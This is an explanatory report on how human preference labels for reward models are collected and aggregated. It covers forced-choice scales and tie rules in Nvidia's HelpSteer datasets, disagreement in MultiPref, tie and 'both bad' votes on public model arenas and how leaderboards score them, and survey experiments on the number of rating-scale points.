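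The scale forced a choice, so the designers told annotators to break real ties by choosing the shorter response, and to use their own judgement in the unlikely case that the lengths were equal. Random choices in these cases would cancel out over many pairs, but consistently choosing the shorter response adds a preference for brevity to the data. A reward model trained on the labels can't distinguish annotators who liked the shorter response from those who followed the rule. The rule also raises agreement on pairs where annotators saw no difference in quality.

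The next table shows the distribution of the final labels, each the average of the three most similar annotators' ratings of a pair. The figures for "slightly better" come from the paper, and the others are approximate, calculated from its reported totals, mean and standard deviation.

| Final label | In favour of Response 1 | In favour of Response 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Much better | about 8% | about 8% |
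| Better | about 13% | about 15% |
| Slightly better | 14.8% | 18.5% |

The remaining 22% have a final label of zero.

Overall, 41.6% of labels favour the second response and 36.5% the first, and most of that lean comes from the mildest label. Nvidia's researchers suggest that stronger models may have supplied the second response more often, or that annotators remembered best what they had read last. Under the ordered logit model, a constant advantage for one side would put roughly a third of the lean into the "much better" labels, but they account for almost none of it. This gives some reason to favour the second explanation, because the pattern looks more like annotators who couldn't tell the responses apart and chose the later one. However, averaging blurs the pattern, and shorter responses may have happened to come second.

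### How averaging makes ties and agreement

The zeros in this table represent disagreement between annotators, not ties. *HelpSteer2-Preference* discarded a pair if its three most similar answers were more than two points apart, so three retained answers can favor different responses only if all three are "slightly better" votes, split two to one. Except for the few pairs with fewer than three usable answers, every zero in the dataset is such a split, and every other label means the three retained annotators preferred the same response.

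Choosing the three most similar answers can also turn disagreement into consensus. If annotators see no difference between two responses and toss a coin to choose between the two "slightly better" buttons, three annotators will all agree 25% of the time. With four annotators, at least three will agree 62.5% of the time, and with five, at least three always will. Whenever at least three agree, the builders would keep three matching votes and record a consistent slight preference.

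This weakens one argument for forcing a choice. Before comparing the responses, the same annotators had rated each one on a five-point scale. When the two responses had the same helpfulness rating, the final preference label still favoured one of them in 45.5% of cases. The researchers take this as evidence that comparisons reveal finer differences than ratings. They may well be right, but coin tosses alone could produce 45.5% with a suitable mix of three, four and five annotators, and the shorter-response rule would push it higher.

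Agreement between annotators rises in the same way. The researchers measured it with quadratic-weighted Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and penalises large disagreements much more than small ones. Kappa was 0.489 for the raw answers, 0.843 after the builders selected similar answers and removed the widest disagreements, and 0.878 after they also removed the zeros. The last two figures reflect the selection as much as the annotators' consistency, so a developer who plans to buy one judgement per pair should expect a kappa closer to 0.489.

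Weighted kappa also mixes direction with strength. It penalises two annotators who choose "slightly better" for opposite responses no more than two who choose "slightly better" and "much better" for the same response. Only the first disagreement matters for a reward model trained on binarised labels. A kappa of 0.489 therefore can't be converted into a percentage of pairs on which two people would choose the same response, or compared with the 63% or the 77%.

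### The same scale with different results

Nvidia used the same six answers for a much larger dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which has 40,476 labelled pairs from more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions. Scale AI, which had supplied the annotators for the earlier dataset, shared the work with a second company, Translated. The prompts came from real ChatGPT conversations in ShareGPT, which holds conversations that users had volunteered by April 2023, and WildChat, which runs to April 2024.

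| Data | Annotators from | Prompts from | Final labels cluster near | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *HelpSteer2-Preference* | Scale AI | ShareGPT | 0 | 1.72 |
| *HelpSteer3-Preference*, general | Scale AI | WildChat | −2 and +2 | 2.04 |
| Science and mathematics | Scale AI | WildChat | −2 and +2 | 2.06 |
| Code | Scale AI | ShareGPT | −2 and +2 | 1.92 |
| Languages other than English | Translated | ShareGPT | 0 | 1.70 |

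Wang and colleagues offer two explanations for the difference in shape. Scale AI may have trained its annotators, openly or not, to give stronger judgements, while Translated's annotators hedged more. Or the multilingual prompts may have been easier, so the models' responses differed less.

Neither explanation alone accounts for all five rows. Scale AI's annotators produced a single cluster around zero in the earlier dataset, and the code prompts came from ShareGPT but produced two clusters. Scale AI may have changed its training between the two projects, or differences between two pieces of code may be easier to see. The pairs also came from 17 models of very different sizes, and pairing a weak model with a strong one should produce strong preferences on any scale.

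Averaging probably sharpened the two peaks. Two votes for "slightly better" and one for "much better" average to 1.67, which rounds to "better", whereas a final "much better" requires two votes for "much better" and a third for "better" or above. If three annotators favoured the same response but chose the strength at random, 19 of the 27 combinations would round to "better".

All five sets of labels came from a form with the same wording, the same number of points and no option for ties, yet their distributions differ about as much as distributions of preferences can. If a five-point dataset and an eight-point dataset differed by that much, it would be a mistake to attribute the difference to the number of points.

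Kappa also depends on the distribution of the labels, because it measures disagreement relative to their overall spread. After filtering, it was 0.857 for the multilingual pairs, labeled by Translated's annotators, and 0.896 for the general pairs, labeled by Scale AI's. The reported figures imply that the average squared gap between two annotators was about 0.83 for the multilingual pairs and 0.87 for the general ones. By this rough calculation, Translated's annotators agreed with one another at least as closely as Scale AI's did, and their kappa was lower only because they used the ends of the scale less.

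The two Nvidia projects also treated "neither response is valid" differently. For the earlier dataset, Nvidia left out only the individual answer and used the others. For the later one, it removed the whole pair if any annotator chose that option. If five annotators each rejected both responses 5% of the time, independently of one another, the later rule would discard 23% of pairs.

### A tie option in MultiPref

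Ai2's MultiPref is the main dataset of this kind whose paid annotators could answer that two responses were tied. According to *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), four annotators judged each of about 10,000 pairs on a five-point scale. They either marked a tie or chose the response they preferred and said whether it was "significantly" or only "slightly" better.

The raw kappa for MultiPref was 0.268, far below the 0.489 for Nvidia's forced choice. The table sets these figures beside the others.

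| Data | Scale | Agreement | Basis of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Bai and colleagues | Eight points, no tie | 63% in direction | Workers against researchers, weakest answers removed |
| OpenAI, Stiennon and colleagues | Nine levels of confidence | 77% in direction | Workers against researchers |
| *HelpSteer2-Preference* | Six points, no tie | Kappa 0.489 | Annotators against each other, unfiltered |
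| HelpSteer2 ratings, Zhang and colleagues | Difference between two ratings out of five | Kappa 0.389 | Annotators against each other, unfiltered |
| MultiPref, Zhang and colleagues | Five points with a tie | Kappa 0.268 | Annotators against each other, unfiltered |

The datasets in the last three rows differ in too many other ways to show whether a tie option lowers agreement. Nvidia removed unsafe prompts from HelpSteer2, while MultiPref includes questions such as how to discipline a pet physically, where annotators disagree about whether the model should answer at all. The datasets also used different annotators, different instructions, and different models to write the responses. A higher share of close pairs would also lower kappa under any scale.

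The two HelpSteer2 rows are a fairer comparison because they come largely from the same annotators and the same pairs. The annotators agreed more closely when they compared two responses directly (0.489) than when Zhang and colleagues worked out their preferences by subtracting one rating from the other (0.389). This fits the common view that people compare more consistently than they rate, but two other differences may have contributed. Subtraction can give a zero, which the direct scale doesn't allow, and annotators made the direct comparison after they had already thought about both responses. The result also doesn't isolate the effect of forced choice, because no annotator compared the same pairs on a scale that allowed ties.

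### Splits that a middle label can hide

An annotator who answers "tie" sees no important difference between the two responses, but a middle label in a finished dataset may be the average of answers from people who strongly prefer opposite responses. Zhang and colleagues set out to measure how often annotators split like this.

The researchers counted a pair as diverging if annotators disagreed about which response was better, excluding pairs that received only ties or slight preferences. For HelpSteer2, they used the differences between ratings and treated a gap of two or more as a significant preference. Annotators diverged on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one annotator who significantly preferred it.

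One of their examples asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response lists factors to consider in 356 words, and the other says in 53 words that it depends on the recipient. A person who wants a buying guide and a person who wants a quick answer could each find the choice easy, so a rating of "about the same" would misrepresent both people's preferences.

Zhang and colleagues read samples of diverging pairs and found that length was the most common cause of disagreement, contributing to 38% of the MultiPref pairs and 44% of the HelpSteer2 pairs. Formatting, ambiguous prompts and matters of taste were also common, and a pair could have several causes. Differences in how the responses refused a request contributed to 20% of the MultiPref pairs and none of the HelpSteer2 pairs. Errors in a response contributed to only 14% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2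 pairs. The researchers conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences rather than mistakes or simple noise.

That conclusion has to rest on the reading of samples, because noise alone could produce similar rates of disagreement. Suppose four annotators with identical tastes use a five-point scale with cut-offs at ±0.5 and ±1.5, and their answers vary only through logistic noise. With a reward difference of 1, they would diverge on 49% of pairs and split strongly on 21%. With a difference of 2, they would diverge on 26% and split strongly on 11%. MultiPref's rates of 39% and 11% are not far from this range.

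Diverging pairs in the samples usually differ in something people might reasonably have opinions about, such as length, but that doesn't show that an annotator who preferred the long answer would do so again. Testing this would require asking the same people about the same pairs twice, or checking whether each annotator consistently leans towards long or short answers. The classification also involved some guesswork. When three of the researchers labelled the causes for the same 50 pairs from each dataset, their kappas were only 0.59 and 0.58.

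Disagreements between annotators can disappear when developers combine their votes. If two MultiPref annotators call A significantly better and two say the same of B, the average is a tie. Nvidia's procedure prevents this error by discarding pairs whose three most similar answers are too far apart, but it can still hide a disagreement. If five annotators answer 3, 3, 3, −3 and −3, the three most similar answers are identical, so the pair enters the dataset as "much better", with no record of the two annotators who thought the opposite.

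Zhang and colleagues found that reward models were less confident about ties than about agreed preferences, but not about pairs that split the annotators between the two responses. They trained Bradley–Terry reward models from a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and tested them on 500 held-out pairs from each dataset. A model trained on the majority's choice in MultiPref gave its favoured response an average 79% chance of winning when no annotator had opposed the majority, and 66% when most annotators had called a tie. It was about as confident on split pairs as on agreed ones. Training on every individual vote lowered the averages to 67% for agreed preferences and 58% for ties, but the model still didn't separate split pairs from agreed ones.

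Part of the reason is that a single score for each response cannot represent disagreement. When the researchers instead trained models to predict a range of possible scores, the models were better at identifying the diverging pairs. They scored 0.16 higher than standard reward models on a measure where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. This training requires the individual votes. Both datasets had previously been available only with combined labels, and the researchers released the individual votes with their paper.

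## Ties and votes on public arenas

Visitors to public arenas can vote for a tie, as MultiPref's paid annotators could. An arena is a website where anyone can type a prompt, read responses from two anonymous models and vote on them. The operators use the votes to rank the models. The best-known of these websites, Arena, began at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later renamed LMArena. By June 2026, it had reported more than 82 million votes.

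### What arenas ask voters

*FlagEval-Arena* (Zheng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) lists the four answers that Arena offers: A is better, B is better, tie, and both are bad. These make only three ordered points, because neither of the last two picks a winner, and voters cannot say how much better the winner is. Lambert's textbook includes a five-point scale, but only as a general illustration. Lambert says only that Arena's own form includes a tie.

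These four answers seem to have stayed in use. In 2025, LMArena told voters that they might find two responses tied or neither up to their standards. A guide from the chatbot company Botnation, with figures from July 2026, lists the same choices.

According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), since March 2026 Arena has also turned 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into battles between two randomly chosen models. In these battles, voters can choose A or B, or skip. Arena discards the skips and has counted the remaining votes towards its leaderboards since 12 May.

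FlagEval-Arena, a public arena that Zheng and colleagues launched in late September 2024 mainly for Chinese speakers, uses five graded points. Voters can choose "much better" or "better" for either response, or a tie, and there is a sixth button for "both bad". NVIDIA offers an arena tool for annotators that has five graded answers, a "both bad" option and a skip button.

Judge Arena, a site that compares AI models acting as judges, offered only A, B and tie. In *Add "both bad" option*, a discussion on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, Judge Arena's makers argue that those three answers already cover every case. They say that adding "both bad" would lead to adding "both good" and "both mediocre" too, and that voting would get slower. A user replies that without the button, nobody can tell from the results which tasks are too hard for both models.

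Whether an arena needs a "both bad" option depends on how the votes will be used. A, B and tie cover every answer to the question of which response is better. "Both bad" answers a separate question, whether either response is acceptable. Developers looking for weak spots need that information, but models can be ranked without it. Asking the two questions separately would serve both uses, though it would require a second click.

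### How often voters choose a tie or reject both

Zheng and colleagues compared votes on their site with a sample that Arena's researchers shared in 2023. Two later analyses used much larger sets of Arena votes. Ameli and colleagues analysed 1,374,996 comparisons of 129 chatbots, collected up to September 2024. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used three public datasets: 106,000 battles between text models, 24,000 between models that search the web, and 30,000 between models that read images.

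| Votes | Date | Tie | Both bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena sample, in Zheng and colleagues | Shared in 2023 | 18.75% | 17.16% |
| Arena, Ameli and colleagues | To September 2024 | 20.4% | Probably left out |
| Three Arena datasets, Tang and colleagues | Published in 2025 | 30–40%, probably including "both bad" | |
| FlagEval-Arena, Zheng and colleagues | From September 2024 | 8.64% | 6.27% |

The two entries marked "probably" are inferences from the size of the figures. Counting "both bad" votes as ties raises the tie rate in the 2023 sample from 22.6% to 36%. The lower figure is close to Ameli and colleagues' 20.4%, and the higher one is in the middle of the range that Tang and colleagues give for draws. A tie rate quoted for Arena is therefore unclear unless the source states whether it includes "both bad" votes.

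FlagEval-Arena's share of ties was 54% lower than Arena's. Zheng and colleagues think the most likely cause is their voting form, which lets a hesitant voter choose a milder preference instead. One reason to doubt this is that the share of both-bad votes in the same table was 63% lower, although both sites offered the same both-bad button. Some of those votes may also have moved to the milder buttons, but better models are a simpler explanation, since Arena's sample dates from 2023. The two sites also had different voters, languages and prompts.

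About 68% of FlagEval-Arena's prompts were requests for information, and Zheng and colleagues found that the latest models answered such questions well enough to be hard to tell apart. That should have produced more ties, so the interface may well have reduced them, but the comparison can't show by how much.

In a preliminary analysis, Zheng and colleagues found that ignoring the strength of preference gave much the same ranking of models. They had scored "A is much better" as 1, "A is better" as 0.75, a tie as 0.5, "B is better" as 0.25 and "B is much better" as 0, and then fitted a Bradley–Terry model. This scoring may partly explain the result. If every voter said "A is better", the fitted difference would be log 3, or about 1.1, the same as if 75% of voters had picked A on a two-button form. If a model's lead were already larger than that, each "better" vote for it would reduce the lead.

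### How leaderboards count these votes

Arena's *FAQ* says that the site ranks models with the Bradley–Terry model and counts only votes cast before the voter learns the models' names. The site's 2024 analysis counted each tie as half a win for each side, and its early code treated a both-bad vote the same way. The code quoted in *Human level representation?*, another Hugging Face discussion, gives a score of 0.5 to both "tie" and "tie (bothbad)".

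That early code used Elo, a chess rating system that updates both ratings after each result. If model A is rated 100 points above model B, A's expected score is 0.64. With a step size of 32, A gains 11.5 points for a win and loses 4.5 for a draw, and B gains whatever A loses. If a voter rejects both responses, the vote counts as a draw, so B gains 4.5 points for a response the voter thought was bad.

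Once three or more models are involved, the treatment of ties can change their order as well as the gaps between them. Suppose models X and Y have each played 100 battles against a third model, Z:

| Model | Wins | Ties | Losses | Lead over Z, ties dropped | Lead over Z, ties as half-wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 40 | 40 | 20 | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| Y | 60 | 5 | 35 | 0.54 | 0.51 |

X ranks first if the operator drops ties, and Y ranks first if it splits them. On Arena, the handling of ties seems to have little effect near the top of the ranking. Ameli and colleagues compared rankings from 12 statistical models, some of which did not include ties, and found that the leading chatbots' positions were stable while lower-ranked ones moved more. The rankings differed mainly because some models allowed chatbots' performances to be correlated, and less because of how the models handled ties.

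LMArena later published Arena-Rank, the code behind its leaderboards. The package fits a Bradley–Terry model to the votes, and operators can add features such as response style to the model. The model has no separate probability for a tie, so the package must still convert ties into numbers or drop them. The announcement does not explain how the package handles both-bad votes.

Third-party copies of the data add to the confusion because they describe the vote scores differently. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K* holds 128,287 votes on 53 models from a set that LMArena released in July 2025. It scores a win as 1, a tie as 0.5, and both a loss and a both-bad vote as 0. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* has the same number of votes and models but describes the scores only as loss, tie and win, without mentioning both-bad votes.

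Scoring "both bad" as 0 makes sense if each model receives its own score, because the voter has rejected both responses. It causes problems if each battle has only one score, given to the model listed first (A), because a 0 then counts as a win for the other model (B). In the 2023 sample, voters preferred A and B almost equally often, at 31.6% and 32.5%. Scoring the both-bad votes as losses for A would give A an average of 0.41 and make it seem to trail B by 0.37 in log-odds, or about 63 Elo points, although the number of votes for B would not change.

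Since May 2026, Arena has also been pooling votes from forms with and without a tie option. If it still counts ties as half-wins, the two forms should give somewhat different gaps for the same pair of models. For example, suppose the Rao–Kupper model holds and evenly matched pairs tie 20% of the time. Counting ties as half-wins then shrinks small gaps by 4%. On the form without a tie option, small gaps would be accurate if every undecided voter picked a side, and 20% too large if they all skipped. The same small gap would therefore look between 4% and 25% larger on that form than on the one with a tie option.

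Arena does correct for another problem in those battles, a bias towards the response on the left. Its changelog describes the bias as new, and the 2023 sample shows no lean towards A. The missing tie button is one possible cause, because undecided voters may be pressing the first option they see. But they could skip the vote instead, and people interrupted in the middle of a conversation may also be reading less carefully.

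### Whether a draw describes the question or the models

Counting a tie as half a win assumes that a tie is evidence of equal ability. Tang and colleagues doubt this and suspect that people declare draws mostly because of the question. For example, two models of very different ability can both name the capital of France.

To test the idea, they ran four rating systems through each dataset in chronological order. Each system predicted a win, loss or tie from the current ratings before each battle, then updated the ratings. In one version every result changed the ratings, and in the other ties changed nothing, although the system still had to predict them. Elo moves ratings by a fixed step, while Glicko-2 takes bigger steps when a rating is uncertain. The third is a version of Bradley–Terry that updates after each battle. TrueSkill models each performance as a random sample and a tie as two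 performances that are close.

| Rating system | Average relative gain from ignoring draws | Accuracy on the search dataset, with draw updates | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elo | 3.0% | 43.94% | 45.03% |
| Bradley–Terry | 1.1% | 46.28% | 47.29% |
| Glicko-2 | 0.7% | 46.95% | 47.91% |
| TrueSkill | 0.5% | 46.86% | 46.90% |

Tang and colleagues summarise the relative gain as 1–3%, which on the search dataset means at most about one more correct prediction per hundred battles. Accuracy improved in 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and system, and 18 of 23 comparisons were statistically significant. Leaving out the same number of results at random made almost no difference, so the gain did not come from using less data.

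Ignoring draws spreads the ratings out, so a system that predicts a draw whenever two ratings are close will predict fewer draws. To account for this, Tang and colleagues varied how close the ratings had to be. At every setting, ignoring draws gave a better combination of accuracy on draws and accuracy on decided battles.

The gain from ignoring draws could come from the way these systems update, even if draws are informative about the models. A draw pulls two ratings together, but each win or loss still moves them by a similar amount. Random movements are then larger relative to the gaps between ratings, so they put models in the wrong order more often. That would explain why Elo, with its fixed steps, gained most. In the Bradley–Terry version, as the paper describes it, a draw also applies a full win and a full loss together, which moves the ratings twice as far as half a win would.

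TrueSkill is the fairest test because it models draws properly. Ignoring draws barely helped it, and on the image dataset slightly lowered its accuracy on decided battles, from 69.95% to 69.74%. These small differences support Tang and colleagues' view that draws add little to a ranking.

The Rao–Kupper model, in which a tie does mean that two responses felt close, predicts much the same thing. On the text dataset, the higher-rated model won about 61% of decided battles. For a pair with that win rate, assuming a draw rate of 35% on evenly matched pairs, draws would supply only about 2% of the information about the gap between the two models. An operator could discard them and lose almost no information about the gap, even if every draw were a careful judgement of equality.

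#### Easy questions and close ratings

In their second study, Tang and colleagues sampled 3,000 battles from the text dataset and had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, rate each query's difficulty and subjectivity from 0 to 5. Draws were 1.37 times as likely on queries rated 0 for difficulty and 1.35 times as likely on those rated 0 for subjectivity (highly objective). The most subjective queries produced fewer draws than usual. The other ratings made no significant difference.

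These effects are modest. If 35% of all battles end in a draw, a ratio of 1.37 implies a draw rate of about 48% on the easiest queries, so voters still picked a winner in about half of those battles. The two ratios may also largely reflect the same queries, because a simple factual question is both very easy and very objective.

The draws in these datasets probably combine ties with both-bad votes, which could hide a stronger pattern. Suppose ties fell from 30% on the easiest queries to 10% on the hardest while both-bad votes rose from 5% to 25%. The combined share would stay at 35%, and difficulty would seem irrelevant even though it strongly affected both kinds of vote. Tang and colleagues' explanation, that both models succeed on easy questions, applies only to ties. A much better test would be to repeat the analysis for each kind of vote, which the 140,000-vote set records separately.

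Their remaining evidence is that a small gap in ratings does not predict draws. Across all 106,000 text battles, the draw rate stayed nearly flat as the gap grew, and fell only in the most lopsided tenth, to between 0.89 and 0.96 times the usual rate. This looks damaging to the idea that draws mean equality until one works out what that idea predicts:

| Share of decided battles won by the higher-rated model | Draws under Rao–Kupper |
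|---|---|
| 50% | 35% |
| 61% | 34% |
| 70% | 32% |
| 75% | 30% |

Most pairs of models on Arena are close enough that the predicted draw rate hardly changes. If the favourite won 70% to 75% of decided battles in the most lopsided tenth, draws there would be 6% to 11% less common than in a typical pair, which is about what Tang and colleagues found. The flat line is therefore compatible with both explanations.

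A tie is a judgment about two particular responses. Both the question and the models affect how similar those responses are, but a model's overall rating is a poor guide to any single battle. Someone ranking models can ignore a tie on an easy question because it provides little evidence about which model is better in general. But a reward model scores individual responses to individual prompts, so knowing that two responses are about equally good is useful for training it, however easy the question was.

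### Tie rates that differ between pairs of models

How often two models tie seems to depend on the models as well as the question. If only the question mattered, and all models received similar questions, every pair would tie about equally often. In Ameli and colleagues' data, the plotted tie rates among the 25 highest-ranked chatbots run from about 15% to 40%. Each pair received about 400 votes on average, which gives a 20% tie rate a standard error of two percentage points, so chance can't explain a spread that wide.

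To fit such differences, their factored tie model gives each pair of chatbots its own cut-off. In the Rao–Kupper version, the cut-off for chatbots *i* and *j* is

$$c_{ij} = g_i \cdot \phi_j + g_j \cdot \phi_i$$

where each *g* is a list of numbers that the model learns for a chatbot, and each φ (phi) is a list of numbers that the researchers fix in advance. In the simplest case, with a single φ that is the same for every chatbot, the cut-off is proportional to *g_i* + *g_j*. Each chatbot then has its own tendency to produce ties, and a pair's cut-off combines the two. Longer lists allow for particular combinations, such as two chatbots that tie often with each other but rarely with anyone else. The researchers add the two contributions because, if they multiplied them, one chatbot with a low value would pull down the cut-off for every pair it belonged to.

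The change reduced errors in fitting ties about a hundredfold, from above 10% with a single tie parameter, and improved the fit to wins and losses by a similar amount.

The model by Ameli and colleagues fits the tie rates closely partly because it has so many parameters. The version they use for their main ranking has 20 tie parameters for each of 129 chatbots, or 2,580 for 3,455 pairs. They also report better predictions, which is stronger evidence that the differences between pairs are real.

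The model describes those differences but doesn't explain them. Two versions of the same chatbot may tie often because they give similar responses. But Arena also added and removed chatbots over time, so a pair compared in 2023 had different voters and prompts from a pair compared in 2024, which may also have affected how often they tied. A developer who fitted a single cut-off to all of Arena's votes would get one that is too wide for some pairs and too narrow for others.

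### Arena's votes beside Anthropic's labels

Arena and Anthropic both asked people to compare two responses in a live conversation, but they recorded different parts of the judgement.

| | Arena, ordinary battles | Anthropic, Bai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who answers | Unpaid visitors, on their own prompts | Paid workers, on topics they chose |
| Answers | A, B, tie, both bad | Eight points, no tie |
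| Slight preference | A full win, or a tie | One of the two middle buttons |
| No preference | Tie | One of the two middle buttons |
| Two bad responses | Both bad | One of the two middle buttons |
| Strength of a clear preference | Not recorded | Recorded, but missing from the public data |
| What analysts kept | All four answers, with ties and "both bad" as half-wins in early code | Clear preferences, each as a chosen and a rejected response |

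The raters also differ. Anthropic relied heavily on about 20 workers, whereas Arena's votes come from a huge, changing crowd of untrained people. In September 2025, Arena added a filter that removes votes from people with statistically abnormal patterns, but the site can't ask voters what they meant by "tie".

Arena's voters can also leave without voting, and LMArena tells them there is no pressure to vote if they are unsure which response is better. Some close calls must therefore be missing from its data, and nobody knows how many. Anthropic's workers couldn't skip a close call, because the conversation continued from the response they chose. Arena doesn't need a winner to continue, because it brings in two new models after each vote, according to its *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*.

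Arena and Anthropic's scale differ most in their middle answers. Arena has a separate answer for rejecting two bad responses, while Anthropic's raters used the middle buttons for this and other purposes. Arena voters may still choose "tie" when they have a faint preference. But Arena, unlike Anthropic's scale, doesn't record how much better the preferred response is, so a barely better response and a far better one both count as a win.

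A reward model trained on Anthropic's public data has no examples of responses that are about equally good, so its scores for close pairs depend on what it has learned from pairs where one response is clearly better. Arena's data contain such examples, and a loss that accepts ties could use them to train the model to give both responses similar scores. Arena's data are also noisier, because a hesitant vote for A is recorded the same way as a confident one.

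Neither source shows whether different people would agree about a pair of responses. On Arena, prompts almost never recur, as Stanford AIMS Lab notes, so each pair normally gets a single vote. Researchers therefore can't check Arena's votes for the kind of disagreement found in MultiPref.

Arena's both-bad votes have no counterpart in Anthropic's data. Developers could use them to train a reward model to identify unacceptable responses, but not with the standard loss, which depends only on the difference between two scores. Arena announced in its *Product Changelog* (2026) on 30 July that it had begun to rank models with reward models based on millions of its users' preferences. The announcement does not specify how those reward models treat ties or both-bad votes.

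## Experiments on the number of scale points

Unlike the records from Arena and Anthropic, an experiment can isolate the effect of the number of points by having similar people judge the same material on scales of different lengths. Survey researchers have run such experiments for decades, mostly with questionnaires in which people rate one thing at a time. Fewer experiments have asked people to compare two things, and most of those changed something else along with the number of points.

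### Ratings of restaurants and personality

For *Optimal number of response categories in rating scales*, Preston and Colman (2000) asked 149 people, mostly undergraduates at the University of Leicester, to rate a store or restaurant they knew. Each person answered the same five questions, about qualities such as promptness and range of choice, eleven times. They used every scale length from 2 to 11 points, in random order, and a scale where they could write any number from 0 to 100. One to three weeks later, 129 of them filled in the questionnaire again.

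| Points | Correlation between first and second answers | Correlation with a separate overall rating | "Quick to use", out of 100 | Let them express their feelings, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 86.6 | 17.8 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 86.8 | 40.0 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 85.5 | 52.0 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 85.1 | 63.7 |
| 7 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 83.5 | 69.0 |
| 8 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 83.1 | 68.8 |
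| 10 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 82.9 | 76.0 |
| 101 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 70.6 | 79.3 |

The rise in reliability from 0.88 with two points to 0.94 with eight is about what doubling the number of questions on the two-point questionnaire would achieve, according to the Spearman–Brown formula, which predicts how reliability grows with the number of questions. Most of the gain came from the first few extra points. The two-point scale was significantly less reliable than those with six to ten points, but the five-point scale was not significantly less reliable than any longer one. None of the differences in the third column was statistically significant.

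The respondents liked the ten-point scale best overall, closely followed by the seven-point and nine-point scales. They found the two-point scale quick to use but far too crude. Nobody timed the answers, so the finding about speed is based only on the respondents' opinions.

Each person used all eleven scales in one questionnaire, so they may have remembered their earlier answers and tried to match them. Simms and colleagues (2019) avoided this problem in *Does the Number of Response Options Matter?* by randomly assigning 1,358 undergraduates to different versions of a personality questionnaire. The versions had from 2 to 11 options, or a line to mark. Measurements were less precise with two to five options, and neither adding options beyond six nor using the line improved the results. Validity, meaning how well scores relate to other things they should predict, did not decline in the same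 way on short scales.

Rakhshani, Donnellan and colleagues (2024) ran a later replication with another personality questionnaire in *Does the Number of Response Options Matter for the BFI-2?* They used samples of 893 and 1,213 people and found that the number of options affected how the scores were distributed. Abulela and Khalaf reviewed the research on validity in *Does the Number of Response Categories Impact Validity Evidence in Self-Report Measures?* and found inconsistent results. They recommend interviewing a sample of future respondents about what each option means to them before choosing the number of options.

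Longer scales can raise reliability without raising validity, partly because they leave more room for personal habits. Someone who always circles the ends of a scale will do so again three weeks later, which raises the correlation between their two sets of answers without revealing anything more about the restaurant. This suspicion goes back at least to 1950, and Weijters, Cabooter and Schillewaert (2010) repeat it in *The Effect of Rating Scale Format on Response Styles* to explain why they studied these habits.

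### Extra points and the direction of answers

Weijters and colleagues randomly assigned 1,207 Dutch-speaking men from a Belgian internet panel to scales of four, five, six or seven points. Some scales had words on every point and others only at the ends. Each man rated how much he agreed with 21 statements on unrelated subjects, so that any overall pattern would reflect the scale and his answering habits rather than his views on one topic.

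An agreement scale has two sides, like a scale for comparing two responses. When each side had three grades instead of two, the men in the study chose the end points less often, but the balance between agreeing and disagreeing did not change. The researchers had expected this, because extra grades let people qualify an opinion without reversing it. Part of the drop in extreme answers occurs because each end point covers a smaller range of opinion when there are three grades on a side.

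The experiment also included two statements about trying or buying a product. The share of men who agreed ranged from 22.6% to 60.6% across statements and formats. Labels and a midpoint significantly affected that share, but the extra grade did not.

When only the ends of the scale had labels, the extra grade led more men to contradict themselves. For example, some disagreed that they loved a brand and also disagreed that it was a very bad brand. The extra grade had no significant effect on contradictions when every point had a label. If comparison scales work the same way, a long scale with a sentence for each point, like Nvidia's, should confuse annotators less than one with labels only at the ends.

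### Grading texts and images

Experiments on computer-generated text and images are closer to preference annotation. *Discrete vs. Continuous Rating Scales for Language Evaluation in NLP* (Belz and Kow, 2011) compared two scales for rating qualities such as fluency and clarity. People rated texts one at a time, some by choosing from seven labelled points and others by moving a pointer along an unmarked line. For each scale, 22 university staff rated weather forecasts and eight linguistics students rated descriptions of pictures. Programs wrote most of the texts, and people wrote the rest.

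The two scales gave the texts' sources almost the same average scores, with correlations between 0.94 and 0.96. Of 166 possible differences between sources, 73 were statistically significant on the line and 69 on the seven-point scale. Agreement between raters was sometimes higher on one scale and sometimes on the other. Belz and Kow report that their raters strongly preferred the line, but its finer answers added very little to the results.

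*Comparison of four subjective methods for image quality assessment* (Mantiuk, Tomaszewska and Mantiuk, 2012) reports one of the few experiments with a graded scale for comparing two things. The researchers degraded or sharpened each of ten photographs to several levels. In one method, observers saw two versions of a photograph and had to pick the better one. In another, they moved a slider to show which version was better and by how much, and could leave it at zero if they saw no difference. The other two methods used five-point ratings. Each method had its own group of observers, who repeated the experiment three times on different days.

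All four methods ranked the images almost identically. Forced choice was the most sensitive to small differences, significantly more so than either rating method. The slider's sensitivity fell between that of forced choice and the rating methods, and did not differ significantly from any of them. The researchers estimated that distinguishing light from medium compression in a typical photograph would take 26 measurements with either forced choice or the slider, while distinguishing medium from heavy compression would take 29 with forced choice and 48 with the slider.

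The slider was also slower. The researchers calculated how many times observers could compare a full set of versions of a photograph in half an hour:

| Versions in the set | Forced choice | Slider | Extra time per set with the slider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 170 | 130 | 31% |
| 5 | 80 | 52 | 54% |
| 10 | 34 | 21 | 62% |

The ordered logit model predicts that a perfect slider would give a third more information per comparison on evenly matched pairs. If each comparison took 31% longer, the slider would give barely more information per hour, and if it took 62% longer, it would give less. The slider could still be worth the extra time on unevenly matched pairs, where the model predicts a much larger gain, but the researchers measured sensitivity on pairs with small differences.

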